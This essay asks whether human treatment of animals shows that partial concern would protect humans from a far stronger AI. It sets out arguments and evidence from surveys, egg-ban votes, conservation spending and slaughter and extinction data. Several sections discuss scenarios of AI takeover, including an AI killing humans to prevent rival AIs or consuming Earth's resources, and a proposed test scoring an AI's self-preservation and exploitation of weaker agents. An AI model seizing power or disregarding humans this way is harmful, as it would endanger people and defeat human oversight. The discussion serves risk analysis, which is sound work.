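# Human treatment of animals as a test of whether partial concern protects weaker beings

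## The comparison between animals under humans and humans under AI

The comparison between animals under human power and humans under artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument by analogy about what happens to weak beings when much stronger ones care about them only a little. Most people wish animals well, but humans also eat them in enormous numbers, build on the land where they live, and have driven some species extinct. Many writers on the risks of AI take this record as a warning of how AI systems far more capable than humans might treat humans. Others point instead to pets, nature reserves and the money people spend on keeping rare species alive.

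People usually make the comparison in only a few sentences. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave a typical version in *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*, a short film that The Guardian released in November 2023. He did not expect AI to hate humans. He said that humans don't hate animals either and feel a lot of affection for them, but when they want a highway between two cities "we are not asking the animals for permission". He thought that humans and fully autonomous AIs would by default end up in the same relationship. The AI equivalent of the highway might be solar panels and data centers, which he called pretty likely to cover the entire surface of the Earth one day.

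A *misaligned* AI is an AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces such aims to people giving a machine a fixed objective when they cannot state everything they want completely and correctly. The machine does not have to become conscious or invent its own goals. A *takeover* happens when AI systems seize effectively all power from humans against their will. *Partial concern* means giving some weight to another being's interests, but much less than to one's own aims. Sutskever's highway builders have partial concern for the animals in their way.

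If developers fail to give an AI the aims they intended and it takes over, people often hope that it would still care about humans a little, and that this would be enough to protect them. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, lists this hope among the usual replies to the claim that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. The animal comparison is an attempt to answer that reply.

### The argument in five steps

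Spelled out, the pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Humans have partial concern for animals.
2. Humans are far stronger than other animals.
3. Where human and animal interests conflict, animals fare badly.
4. After a takeover, an AI with partial concern for humans would stand to humans, in the relevant respects, as humans stand to animals.
5. So partial concern would not protect humans.

Premises 1 to 3 are about people and animals, and observation can settle them, at least roughly. In premise 2, "stronger" means having more power in Russell's sense, the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Premise 1 matters because the argument depends on harm done by people who would sincerely prefer the animals to be well. Without it, the record would be evidence only of the effects of indifference. Premise 4 extends the argument from animals to AI, and most of the disagreement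 is about it.

Even if all four premises hold, step 5 goes somewhat further than they do, because premise 3 is about cases of conflict and the conclusion omits that condition. People leave most deep-sea worms alone, for example, because they have no reason to disturb them. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that a powerful AI would want something humans need. Soares suggests that an AI could use the energy in the living world as fuel, or could enclose the sun to collect its output, which would leave the Earth to freeze. The strength of such motives would depend on how much the AI stood to gain, which facts about cows or deer cannot establish.

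### History of the comparison

The comparison dates back to at least June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who was then farming sheep in the province. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life and predicts that man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler argues that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly on the whole, and that machines will treat people kindly too, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He nevertheless ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. The kindness he predicts depends on machines needing people and hardly at all on their concern for people, so it would last only until machines could maintain and reproduce themselves, which Butler concedes may one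 day happen.

Later writers focused on control rather than farm animals. Alan Turing told a Manchester audience in 1951 that at some stage people should expect machines to take control. Russell, who quotes the lecture, finds the thought natural because intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans are trying to build something more intelligent than themselves. He called this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

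A wiki page from the research group AI Impacts, *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), sets out the general form in steps. The argument is that humans dominate other species because of their superior cognitive abilities, that a "species" with greater abilities would therefore take control from humans and the future would lose most of its value, and that AI will be that species. The page also lists replies. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them, a calculator is better than everyone at sums, and humans may owe their position less to individual brains than to culture, which lets them store and pass on what they learn. These replies weaken the inference from intelligence to power. They weaken the five steps above less, because those steps start from the fact that humans have power, whatever its source, and are about how much concern would protect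 humans once a takeover has given AI similar power.

Neither the gorilla problem nor the second species argument includes a premise about how much the stronger species cares about the weaker one. That question became prominent in 2023, when Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated it. Soares granted that people have not killed all the cows, but said that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile and that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them around. He wrote that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them too, but that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. Christiano replied that sparing humans would take so few of a powerful AI's resources that even tiny preferences,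 for or against, would decide whether it spared them.

In the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Christiano cited the treatment of animals as a reason for hope. He argued that humans, the one clear example of an intelligent species, care a little about what powerless creatures want, and that this is evidence against assuming an AI would not care at all. Soares doubted that human care takes the form of giving creatures what they want.

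Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), all of IBM Research, propose a test based on this comparison in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*. They model their Shepherd Test on the shepherd, who tends, guards and sometimes culls a flock. The test places a capable AI among weaker agents to see whether it looks after them, controls them for its own ends, uses or sacrifices them, and can morally justify what it did. In their main example, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the household runs. It could free the cleaning robot when that robot gets stuck, or keep the pet from its charger to save power.

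The formal version of the test scores the AI from 0 to 1 on four measures: instrumental use of the weaker agents (I), control over them (C), care that brings no direct benefit (K) and priority for its own preservation (P). The AI passes if each score reaches its threshold. The thresholds for I, C and P are far above 0.5, while the one for K lies between two values, α and β, that the paper does not specify. Passing therefore means treating weaker agents much as people treat animals. This conflicts with the paper's introduction, which says a passing AI would recognize the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it. The test is also supposed to examine moral justification, but none of the scores measures it.

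The proposal includes no experiments, so it supplies no evidence for premise 4. The household scenario seems more useful than the pass mark. An experimenter could vary how much the robot must give up to let the pet recharge, and find the point at which it stops caring for the pet. This would not require an analogy with animals. A result from a supervised robot would still be weak evidence about an AI that nobody could switch off.

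### Illustration and evidence

The animal case illustrates how weak concern can give way when interests conflict. The highway builder is fond of deer and builds anyway. One such case is enough to refute the idea that a being who cares about another will therefore leave it unharmed, whether or not AI resembles humans in any other way. To serve as evidence, the case must also support a general claim about how powerful minds behave, and through that a forecast about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* similarly distinguishes the heuristic role of analogies, which is to suggest ideas, from their justificatory role, but adds that the two are not entirely separable.

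Barnett (2024), in *Against most AI risk analogies*, complains that writers on AI slide from using an analogy to show that something is possible to using it to show that it is likely. His example is the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that may maul its keeper once it grows up. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee illustrates well that misalignment is possible, but using it to show that misalignment is likely requires a reason for choosing the chimpanzee over the dog. The same question about the choice of animal applies to the five steps, since people stand in very different relations to battery hens, garden birds and their own pets.

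A commenter on Barnett's post defended analogies, arguing that Barnett's own "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends also rests on intuition, and that an openly stated analogy at least lets everyone see the argument. In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the second species argument "very far from airtight logic" but keeps it as an intuition pump.

Saylor Academy's *Analogical Arguments*, a logic text, gives the example of a driver who expects a new Subaru to be reliable because earlier ones were. If the driver has owned only one, the inference is weak. Humans are likewise only one species, so their treatment of animals is weak evidence that powerful minds usually harm weaker ones, or that they usually protect them. This is less of a problem for Christiano, who claims only that a trace of concern for weaker beings is not extremely rare among minds. A single clear instance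 is decent evidence for that. But if human kindness is a reason to expect kindness in AI, other human traits may carry over too. Another commenter in the 2023 exchange asked why an AI with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of pleasure in exercising arbitrary power over others.

Sutskever has drawn both lessons from the comparison. Two years after the highway remark, he cited human empathy for animals as a reason for hope in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One might argue that this empathy is not big enough, he said, "but it exists". He attributed it to the brain modeling others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, because that is efficient, and he thought a sentient AI might come to care about sentient life in a similar way. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs and that humans would be a very small fraction of the total.

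The hopeful argument keeps premises 1, 2 and 4 but replaces premise 3 with the observation that humans keep and protect some animals, at least where they are fond of them or where doing so requires little sacrifice. It concludes that partial concern would protect some humans. Both arguments can be right. Horses fit each of them, since most of the horse population disappeared but horses are in no danger of dying out.

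Recent academic work also gives reasons both to limit and to extend concern for weaker beings. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, draws partly on animal ethics to suggest principles by which a sentient superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might judge humans. One principle is that beings with lower sentience receive fewer privileges and resources. Another, which Van Belle calls "recurprocity", is that a being treats its inferiors well in the hope that its own superiors will do the same. Van Belle has high confidence in both principles but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports either.

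### What "protected" can mean

Some of the distance between the two readings comes from the word "protected", which covers three outcomes.

| Outcome | Among animals | For humans after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Not being killed off | Horses after the automobile: far fewer, but the species survives | Some humans remain alive |
| Being kept on the stronger party's terms | A pet, or an animal in a zoo | Humans live where and how the AI prefers |
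| Living as one wishes | A wild population on land that people leave alone | Humans go on directing their own lives and societies |

Wishing a kind of being well does not ensure its survival. One participant in the 2023 exchange under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* liked chickens, loathed factory farming, and would have spent a large fraction of their resources to end it, but would not have minded a future without chickens. This kind of concern is a wish that any chickens that exist should not suffer, and it is also satisfied if there are no chickens.

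Soares did not rule out that humans might get a small future in what he called an alien zoo, or on an asteroid that the AI had turned into a computer. He also suspected that an AI that cared about something like humans would remake them to its taste, as people who preserve the environment might alter it to suit their own. These possibilities mattered little to him compared with the loss of the wider future. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the cosmos. The objection seems fair within limits, since a forecast of a few million people in a well-run reserve is good news by the first row of the table and terrible news by the third. Russell's gorillas are in the same position, because conservationists may well save the species, but it would still have only the future that humans allow it.

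### Where the analogy could fail

How far premise 4 holds depends on why animals fare badly. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* describes two relevant theories of analogy. Mary Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, which hold between the two things compared, from vertical relations, which connect the properties within each thing. Paul Bartha argued that her theory relies too heavily on horizontal relations, and focused on the link between the properties the two cases share and the property the argument carries over. Here the shared properties are a great difference in power and partial concern on the stronger side, and the property carried over is bad treatment. Listing more ways AI resembles a new species would add little. The argument is strong if the difference in power and the partial concern cause the bad treatment of animals, and weak if the cause is something that has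 no counterpart between AI and humans.

The comparison holds better for habitat loss than for farming. Farmers confine chickens because people want to eat them, but an AI would have no such appetite; Butler observed that machines cannot eat people as people eat sheep. Highways harm animals by taking their land, and an AI with large building plans would need land too.

The comparison could fail because the two cases differ in several ways. Sparing animals often requires people to give up things they want a good deal, whereas an AI with vastly more resources might be able to spare humans by giving up very little. Developers shape AI systems and train them on human writing, whereas deer did not shape human minds. Barnett expects AIs to emerge within human society, fluent in its languages and selected by people for being kind and helpful. They would also start out among laws, contracts and markets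 that humans made. Humans could also tell an AI in detail what they want, which cows cannot do with humans.

Unlike herd animals, humans can also organize, bargain and fight back. That might give an AI a reason to negotiate with them, but Soares counts it as a reason to kill them, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another.

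## How much humans care about animals

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that humans have partial concern for animals, but few people have tried to estimate how much. Christiano did in his 2023 exchange with Soares, where he thought it safe to say that humans would collectively give "much more than 1/millionth of our resources" to protecting what existing weak agents want, with cows getting only a small part of the total. He was interested only in very low levels of kindness, at which a species would make a trivial effort for a weaker one but not a big sacrifice. He granted that people kill cows to get something they want, but he thought they would not do it for arbitrarily slight reasons.

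A millionth is a low threshold. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, it is five cents. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so for humanity as a whole it is somewhat over $100 million.

Evidence that humans care about animals has to show people giving something up for the animals' sake. A city that protects a forest to keep its reservoir clean doesn't count, because it would protect the forest even if no animals lived there. Christiano's wording is stricter, because it requires that the resources go toward what the animals themselves want. Attitude surveys show how widespread concern is and which animals it reaches, but they show little about what people would sacrifice. Votes, purchases and budgets are better evidence of that.

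### What people say they would do

*Speciesism* means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) presents a questionnaire to measure it. Respondents rate six statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The 1,108 Americans in the main online sample averaged 3.64, slightly below the midpoint of 4, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Statements about whether eating animals is wrong formed a separate cluster, only moderately correlated with the rest (−0.35). People can apparently reject the idea that animals count for less and still see nothing wrong with eating them.

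In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) told 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults that two boats were sinking and that nobody aboard could swim. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to 100. Participants could save one boat or say they could not decide.

| Dilemma | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
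| One human or one dog | 35% human, 28% dog | 85% human, 8% dog |
| One human or one pig | 57% human, 18% pig | 93% human, 3% pig |
| One human or 100 dogs | 71% dogs | 61% human |

Wilks and Caviola write in their abstract that almost all adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. This overstates the result for dogs, where 61% chose the human. In a smaller second study, they asked which boat a character who always does the right thing would save, and got similar answers.

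An adult who saves one human rather than 100 dogs seems to value a dog's life at less than a hundredth of a human's. Because the dilemmas stop at 100 animals, we cannot tell from them whether that value is very small, such as a thousandth, or zero. Christiano's estimate depends on this distinction. The dilemmas are also hypothetical, and a person may choose the human for reasons other than speciesism. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, who gave the same dilemmas to AI models in *Speciesism in AI* (2025), point out that a respondent may be thinking of the human's longer life expectancy or of the people who depend on that human.

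Another possible reason is *capacity-based ranking*, giving beings moral priority according to their mental abilities. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tested this in six studies with 2,217 participants (*Humans first*, 2022). Most participants still put the human first when the animal had equal or greater mental capacities, so ability cannot be the whole explanation. Ability still played a part, because participants gave somewhat more weight to the more capable individual when other things were equal.

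Children differ from adults mainly in giving less weight to species. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told children and adults in the United States and Spain a story in which a magical snowfall had made some people and some monkeys much cleverer than others. Children favored humans less than adults did, largely regardless of how clever each party was. Wilks and Caviola had earlier suggested that people learn the strong adult preference for humans during adolescence. They did not observe this change, because the 9-year-olds in their sample answered much like the 5-year-olds. If the suggestion is right, adults' concern for animals depends partly on upbringing and could be higher or lower in another society.

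### Votes and purchases

In November 2018, more than 60% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Yet *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) cites retail data showing that cage-free eggs made up only 14% of the eggs people consumed. Most of those who voted for the ban must have usually bought the eggs it prohibited. Ten years earlier, 63.5% of California voters had backed another measure against cages, when less than 10% of egg sales were cage-free or organic (Malone, 2016).

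Voters who never buy eggs cannot explain much of the gap between votes and purchases, since 94% of American households buy eggs, according to the trade publication WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?* Ignorance explains more of it, because some shoppers believe that the eggs they buy are already cage-free. In a laboratory experiment by Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, participants chose between real snacks, some made with eggs from caged hens, and then voted on whether to ban such eggs. Clear information about the eggs narrowed the gap, but the economist Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that the share voting for a ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of snacks bought that contained cage-free eggs.

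Vukina and colleagues argue that the gap is what one should expect if hen welfare is a public good, something that matters to people whoever pays for it. Suppose that each carton of caged eggs sold, whoever buys it, bothers a shopper as much as losing λ dollars would. Cage-free eggs cost *d* dollars more per carton. By switching, the shopper removes a single carton of caged eggs from the market, so switching is worthwhile only if λ is at least *d*. A ban also removes the cartons that *N* other people would have bought, and the shopper still pays only *d* extra. Supporting the ban is therefore worthwhile if

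λ ≥ *d* / (*N* + 1).

Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1 more per carton than caged eggs, and a shopper is one of 1,000 people who each buy a carton of caged eggs. The shopper will switch only if the improvement in the hens' welfare is worth at least $1 per carton to them. A ban on caged eggs would also cost the shopper $1, but it would make all 1,000 buyers switch, so the shopper would need to value the improvement at only a tenth of a cent per carton to want the ban.

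On this account, the vote shows that concern for hens is common, but not whether it is strong. In a large market, almost anyone who cares at all would vote yes. The model would then imply that the 40% or so who voted no did not care about hens. That is too simple, since a person might care about hens but oppose a ban because poorer families would pay more for food. The explanation is also contested, and Vukina and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory experiment found no support for it and some support for the idea that people go along with what others do.

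Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, used the local vote shares and egg prices to estimate that the reform was worth about $20 per person a year to voters, only about $3 of which was reflected in their purchases. California's output per person was then around $75,000, so voters valued one reform affecting one kind of animal at more than 250 millionths of it. This is probably the best piece of evidence for Christiano's estimate, because caged hens are neither rare nor pets. The $20 figure may still be too high. One ballot almost never decides a referendum, so people can vote like the person they want to be without expecting their vote to cost them anything.

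Studies of shopping choices show less concern for animals. Lusk (2018) projected that cage-free eggs would take 64% of the market against otherwise identical unlabeled eggs at the same price, 45% if they cost 50 cents more per dozen, and 33% if they cost a dollar more. Even at the same price, the cage-free share fell to 41% when the cage-free eggs were brown and the competing eggs were white and labeled as natural and rich in omega-3. Shell color and labels therefore outweighed the hens' living conditions for roughly a quarter of shoppers. Caputo (2023) found that 55% of American egg buyers chose mainly by price and did not distinguish between cage and cage-free eggs.

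Fewer people give up meat altogether. Woolley and two co-authors tracked the grocery purchases of 40,000 to 60,000 American households from 2004. The share that bought no meat in a given month rose from about 5.0% to 6.2% by the end of 2019, while total meat consumption held steady or grew. These figures overstate how many people avoid meat out of concern for animals, because some of the households were just eating out more.

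### Conservation and charity

People spend more on their pets than on conservation, but they get company in return. Of the money spent on animals that nobody keeps, the largest share goes to conservation. *Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020), a report by the Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University, estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019. That was 0.14% to 0.16% of world output of about $88 trillion, or about 1,400 to 1,600 millionths. A broader count by the UN Environment Programme, which includes other spending on natural solutions to human problems, came to about $200 billion for 2022, or 0.2% of output.

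Much of this spending benefits people. About $27 billion of the 2019 total paid for natural infrastructure, mainly the protection of watersheds that supply drinking water, which leaves $97 billion to $116 billion. Parks also bring in tourists, and healthy reefs and mangroves support fisheries and protect coasts from storms. Nobody knows what fraction of the remaining money governments would still spend if none of these benefits existed. If it is only a tenth, that is about $10 billion to $12 billion, or 110 to 130 millionths of world output.

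Christiano's estimate hardly depends on how much conservation spending is discounted as self-interested. A millionth of world output in 2019 was $88 million, so more than 99.9% of conservation spending would have to be self-interested for the rest to fall below that amount. Private philanthropy and conservation charities alone accounted for $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion, or 20 to 40 millionths of world output.

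Charitable giving in general is harder to interpret, because the usual statistics combine animals with the environment. Giving USA, the standard annual survey of American philanthropy, puts donations to the two together at a little over $20 billion in 2024, between 3% and 4% of all giving. People are more generous to animals when they are giving away someone else's money. In one of the 2019 studies, Caviola and colleagues asked 140 participants to divide 100 points between a charity that spared humans a day of suffering and one that did the same for animals at the same cost. The researchers then donated $100 of their money in the proportions chosen. The animals received 32 points on average. Some people also approve of public action on a social cause but would not donate to it. Research by three agricultural economists, summarized in AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*,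 put this group at 10% to 25% of Americans.

Rough estimates put worldwide spending on advocacy for farm animals in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, only a few millionths of world output. If advocacy were all people did for farm animals, this would be roughly what they spend on helping them, but it leaves out the cost of welfare laws, which farmers and shoppers pay.

These figures leave out what people spend on activities that harm animals. One commenter on the 2023 exchange objected that humans put far more into goals that conflict with what animals want, such as producing meat, cheese and eggs, than into protecting them. Similarly, Deutz and colleagues estimated that governments spent $274 billion to $542 billion in 2019 on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harm biodiversity, roughly two to four times what the world spent on conserving it. The objection doesn't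 refute premise 1, since people can have partial concern for animals and still do them a great deal of harm. But it does mean that high spending on animals' behalf is no evidence that they are better off with humans around.

### Individuals, species and favorites

Conservation money and the vote on Proposition 12 reflect different kinds of concern. People who voted against cages wanted each hen to suffer less, even though chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth. Conservationists want a species to survive, and they will sometimes kill many animals for that. New Zealand poisons and traps rats, stoats and possums to save its native birds, though a stoat presumably wants to live as much as a kiwi does. Another commenter in the 2023 exchange observed that humans often do a lot for endangered species while doing almost nothing to give individual animals what they want.

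Christiano wrote that people care a little about individual cows getting what they actually want, which differs from liking how cows look or wanting cows to exist. Conservation spending is therefore weaker support for his claim than its size suggests, even after discounting it for the benefits to humans. Some of this spending helps individual wild animals by preserving the forests they live in, but a government that valued only the survival of species could spend the same money in much the same way.

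People also favor some animals over others. When Caviola and colleagues asked participants to divide points between charities for dogs and for pigs, they gave 69 to the dogs and 31 to the pigs, although the two animals have similar mental and emotional capacities. The participants believed dogs were somewhat more intelligent and better able to suffer, but speciesism scores predicted the split even after the researchers accounted for such beliefs. Familiarity seems to matter too. In the first sinking-boat study, children who were regularly around dogs leaned slightly toward saving dogs over humans, while other children leaned toward saving the humans.

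In *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) found that people preferred dogs over other animals more strongly when asked to think emotionally. When people deliberated, they gave dogs, chimpanzees, elephants and pigs roughly equal moral status, but placed humans further above all four.

Each kind of concern leaves different animals out. A rare beetle benefits from concern for species but little else, since few people worry about the suffering of beetles or find them lovable. Dogs are in no danger of extinction, but people are fond of them, so a stray has a good chance of being rescued. Farmed pigs and chickens, which people raise in enormous numbers, are neither rare nor favorites. They depend entirely on concern for individual animals, which shoppers set aside to save a dollar on a dozen eggs.

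### How unevenly people care

Another objection is that an average hides how much people differ. In a later online discussion of the exchange, one commenter argued that Christiano greatly overestimated how common and strong human kindness is. Humanity has produced Saint Francis, who preached to the birds, and philosophers who held that the suffering of animals does not matter. It has also produced Gandhi and Hitler, and millions of ordinary people followed each of them. The commenter concluded that kindness depends on whom people count as part of their group, and that kindness toward animals or humans outside the group can be, and often has been, zero.

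Psychological research partly supports this. Caviola and colleagues found that people who scored high on speciesism also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. They were more likely to approve of some groups dominating others, and that attitude accounted for most of the link with other prejudices. High scorers also reported less sympathy for people in trouble (a correlation of −0.46). Which animals people care about also varies by place and over time. Some people in China eat dogs, and Hindus revere cows, which Americans eat. Horses have hardly changed since Westerners routinely ate them, but Westerners now mostly do not.

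The one-in-a-million estimate is about humanity as a whole, so differences between people do not refute it. If one person in a thousand gave a thousandth of their income to animals and everyone else gave nothing, the total would still be about a millionth of all income. Christiano thought variety supported his view, because a mind or a society with many different preferences is more likely to include some kindness.

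The objection is stronger against the idea that such a total protects anyone in particular. A small minority can do a lot where its members are free to act alone. Someone who loves donkeys can open a donkey sanctuary without asking the neighbors to care about donkeys. But removing cages from California's egg supply took a majority of voters, because people willing to pay extra for cage-free eggs had changed only the small part of the market they bought themselves.

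## How animals fare under human power

Premise 3 is that animals fare badly where their interests conflict with human interests. People harm animals for at least four reasons: they use animals, take over their habitats, regard some as enemies, and stop keeping those that are no longer worth the expense. An AI might share only one of these reasons, so the comparison depends more on why people harm animals than on how much they harm them.

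### Farming

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every human. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) compiles this figure from UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) data. Most of these animals were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined. Governments report fish by weight, so researchers estimate their numbers by dividing the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of one fish. The estimates below for farmed fish and crustaceans are from Fishcount, a fish welfare project.

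| Animals killed | Number per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 87.9 billion | 2024 |
| Farmed fish | 133 billion (range 86–181 billion) | 2022 |
| Farmed crustaceans | 630 billion (range 310–950 billion) | 2022 |
| Wild-caught fish | 1,100–2,200 billion | average for 2000–2019 |

These counts leave out many deaths. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the first count omits the male chicks that egg producers kill. The fish figures omit farmed fish that die before slaughter and wild fish that crews throw back dead or catch illegally.

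Green Queen, a food news site, reports an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, about 23 billion of them at any one time. Jotautaitė and colleagues describe the usual conditions as overcrowded confinement and slaughter, often without stunning, after a fraction of the natural lifespan. A chicken raised for meat typically lives about six weeks, though it could live for years. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or in a slurry of ice. Of the 30 countries that catch the most wild fish, 19 have some animal welfare law that covers the slaughter of farmed fish, but only Norway and Iceland have welfare codes written for fish.

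The number of land animals slaughtered rose by about 1.85% in 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population, and the number of farmed fish killed each year has increased about ninefold since 1990. Fish farms and other aquaculture produced over 100 million tonnes of animals for the first time in 2024, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026). Numbers are rising partly because people are eating smaller animals. One steer yields as much meat as well over a hundred chickens, so someone who switches from beef to chicken for the sake of the climate will usually cause more animals to live on factory farms.

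Farmers crowd chickens to save money, not out of malice, and crowded chickens still put on weight. Guide dogs and racehorses usually get better care because they do their jobs badly when they are miserable. Being useful to someone stronger is therefore most dangerous for animals that remain useful even when they suffer.

Farming would have a counterpart under AI only if the AI wanted something from humans that it could not get more efficiently elsewhere, and the most efficient way of getting it was bad for them. An AI would have no use for meat or leather, and human bodies are a poor source of energy. Labor is more plausible, at least for a time, and so is research, since an AI might want human subjects to learn how evolved minds work. By one estimate, scientists used about 190 million animals in 2015. An AI would probably need far fewer people for research than live on Earth today, but those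 it used could fare very badly.

### Displacement

People harm many more species by taking over their habitats. Farms and pastures occupy nearly half of the world's habitable land, and most of that land feeds livestock, so eating animals is also a major reason wild animals lose habitat.

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. That is about 18 times the weight of wild mammals, which has fallen to about 60 million tonnes according to the Weizmann Institute's *Protecting Our Planet*.

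Displacement by livestock explains only part of this decline. Nautilus reports that marine mammals have lost some 70% of their biomass since 1850 because of industrial whaling and other hunting. They still make up about two-thirds of the weight of all wild mammals, so most of the lost weight was probably in the sea, where people killed whales for oil and meat. On land, the decline began long before 1850. Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, when nearly all of them were wild, and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Farming then raised the total weight of mammals far above its earlier level while wild mammals kept declining, so livestock did not simply replace them one for one.

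Recorded extinctions are fewer than these figures might suggest. Kristen Saban and John Wiens, then both at the University of Arizona, analyzed 912 species of plants and animals that died out over the past 500 years and found that extinctions peaked about a century ago. Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* that most of these species lived only on islands, where the usual cause of extinction was invasive species such as the rats, pigs and goats that people brought.

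In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) reached a similar result for genera, the groups of related species one level up. They counted 102 genera lost since 1500, or 0.45% of those that specialists have assessed. Of these, 76% lived only on islands, and the worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. In 2023, the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich had studied only land vertebrates and concluded that the loss of genera was accelerating rapidly. They took this as a sign of a sixth mass extinction, usually defined as the loss of at least 75% of species.

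Saban and Wiens have a better case against a rapid acceleration in extinctions than for a general slowdown. According to a passage of their species paper quoted by the blog Climate Science (2026), the decline is statistically significant for arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and for plants, but not for birds, mammals or all species combined. Biologists also often recognize an extinction decades after it happens. Fräßdorf (2026), in *IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, describes the July 2026 update of the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) inventory of species. Most of the animals newly listed as extinct had vanished long before. Biologists did not scientifically describe three of them, small Australian marsupials called mulgaras, until 2023, about sixty years after anyone had last collected one. Counts for recent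 decades will therefore rise as biologists identify more past extinctions, and some of the apparent slowdown may disappear.

Other researchers think the records miss most of the losses. A comment described in the University of Vienna's *Shining a Light on "Dark Extinctions"* argues that undocumented extinctions are the rule and that species loss is accelerating. Robert Cowie of the University of Hawaii and two colleagues objected that an earlier paper by Wiens and Saban compared known extinctions with all identified species, including the many that nobody has checked. Of the roughly 6,000 mollusk species that specialists have evaluated, about 300, or 5%, are known to be extinct. The genus study avoids the problem of unchecked species by using only assessed genera. A preprint, *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction* (2026), calculates that losing 75% of species at modern rates would take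 about 2,600 to 35,000 years. In 49% of its scenarios, scientists would fail to recognize a mass extinction while it was happening.

In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, Ceballos and Ehrlich respond to the argument about extinction counts by saying that steep falls in population, such as those reported among insects, matter more than whether the last individual of a species is still alive. This is particularly relevant to the comparison with AI, because if an AI kept a few thousand humans alive and let everyone else die, *Homo sapiens* would not appear in any count of extinct species.

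Wiens told Science News that 30 or 40% of all species could still die out over the next hundred years because of climate change. He and Saban found that most species now under threat live on the mainland and are losing their habitat, unlike the island species that make up most recorded extinctions.

The Red List includes 50,633 threatened species, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to the Serbian news report *Alarmantni podaci na Crvenoj listi* (2026). This increase is not a good measure of the pace of decline, because IUCN has assessed many more species since 2021 and the share under threat was about 28% in both years. The trend is clearer for birds. More than half of all bird species are in decline, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025), and The Wildlife Society names deforestation, farming and logging as the main causes.

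A stronger party can displace a weaker one without disliking it or wanting anything from it. The freshwater snail *Microcolpia parreyssii* lived only in Lake Pețea in Romania, which warm springs kept at a suitable temperature. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014. Biologists tried to breed the snails they had rescued, but the last one died in June 2016.

An AI would displace humans in the same way if it wanted the land, energy or materials they depend on, or if it changed their environment as a side effect of something else. Such a side effect could come from *industrial expansion*, a rapid build-up of factories, energy and computing by AI that might make Earth uninhabitable. In either case, the AI wouldn't need to have a use for humans or a grudge against them. How much it would lose by leaving Earth habitable is a separate question.

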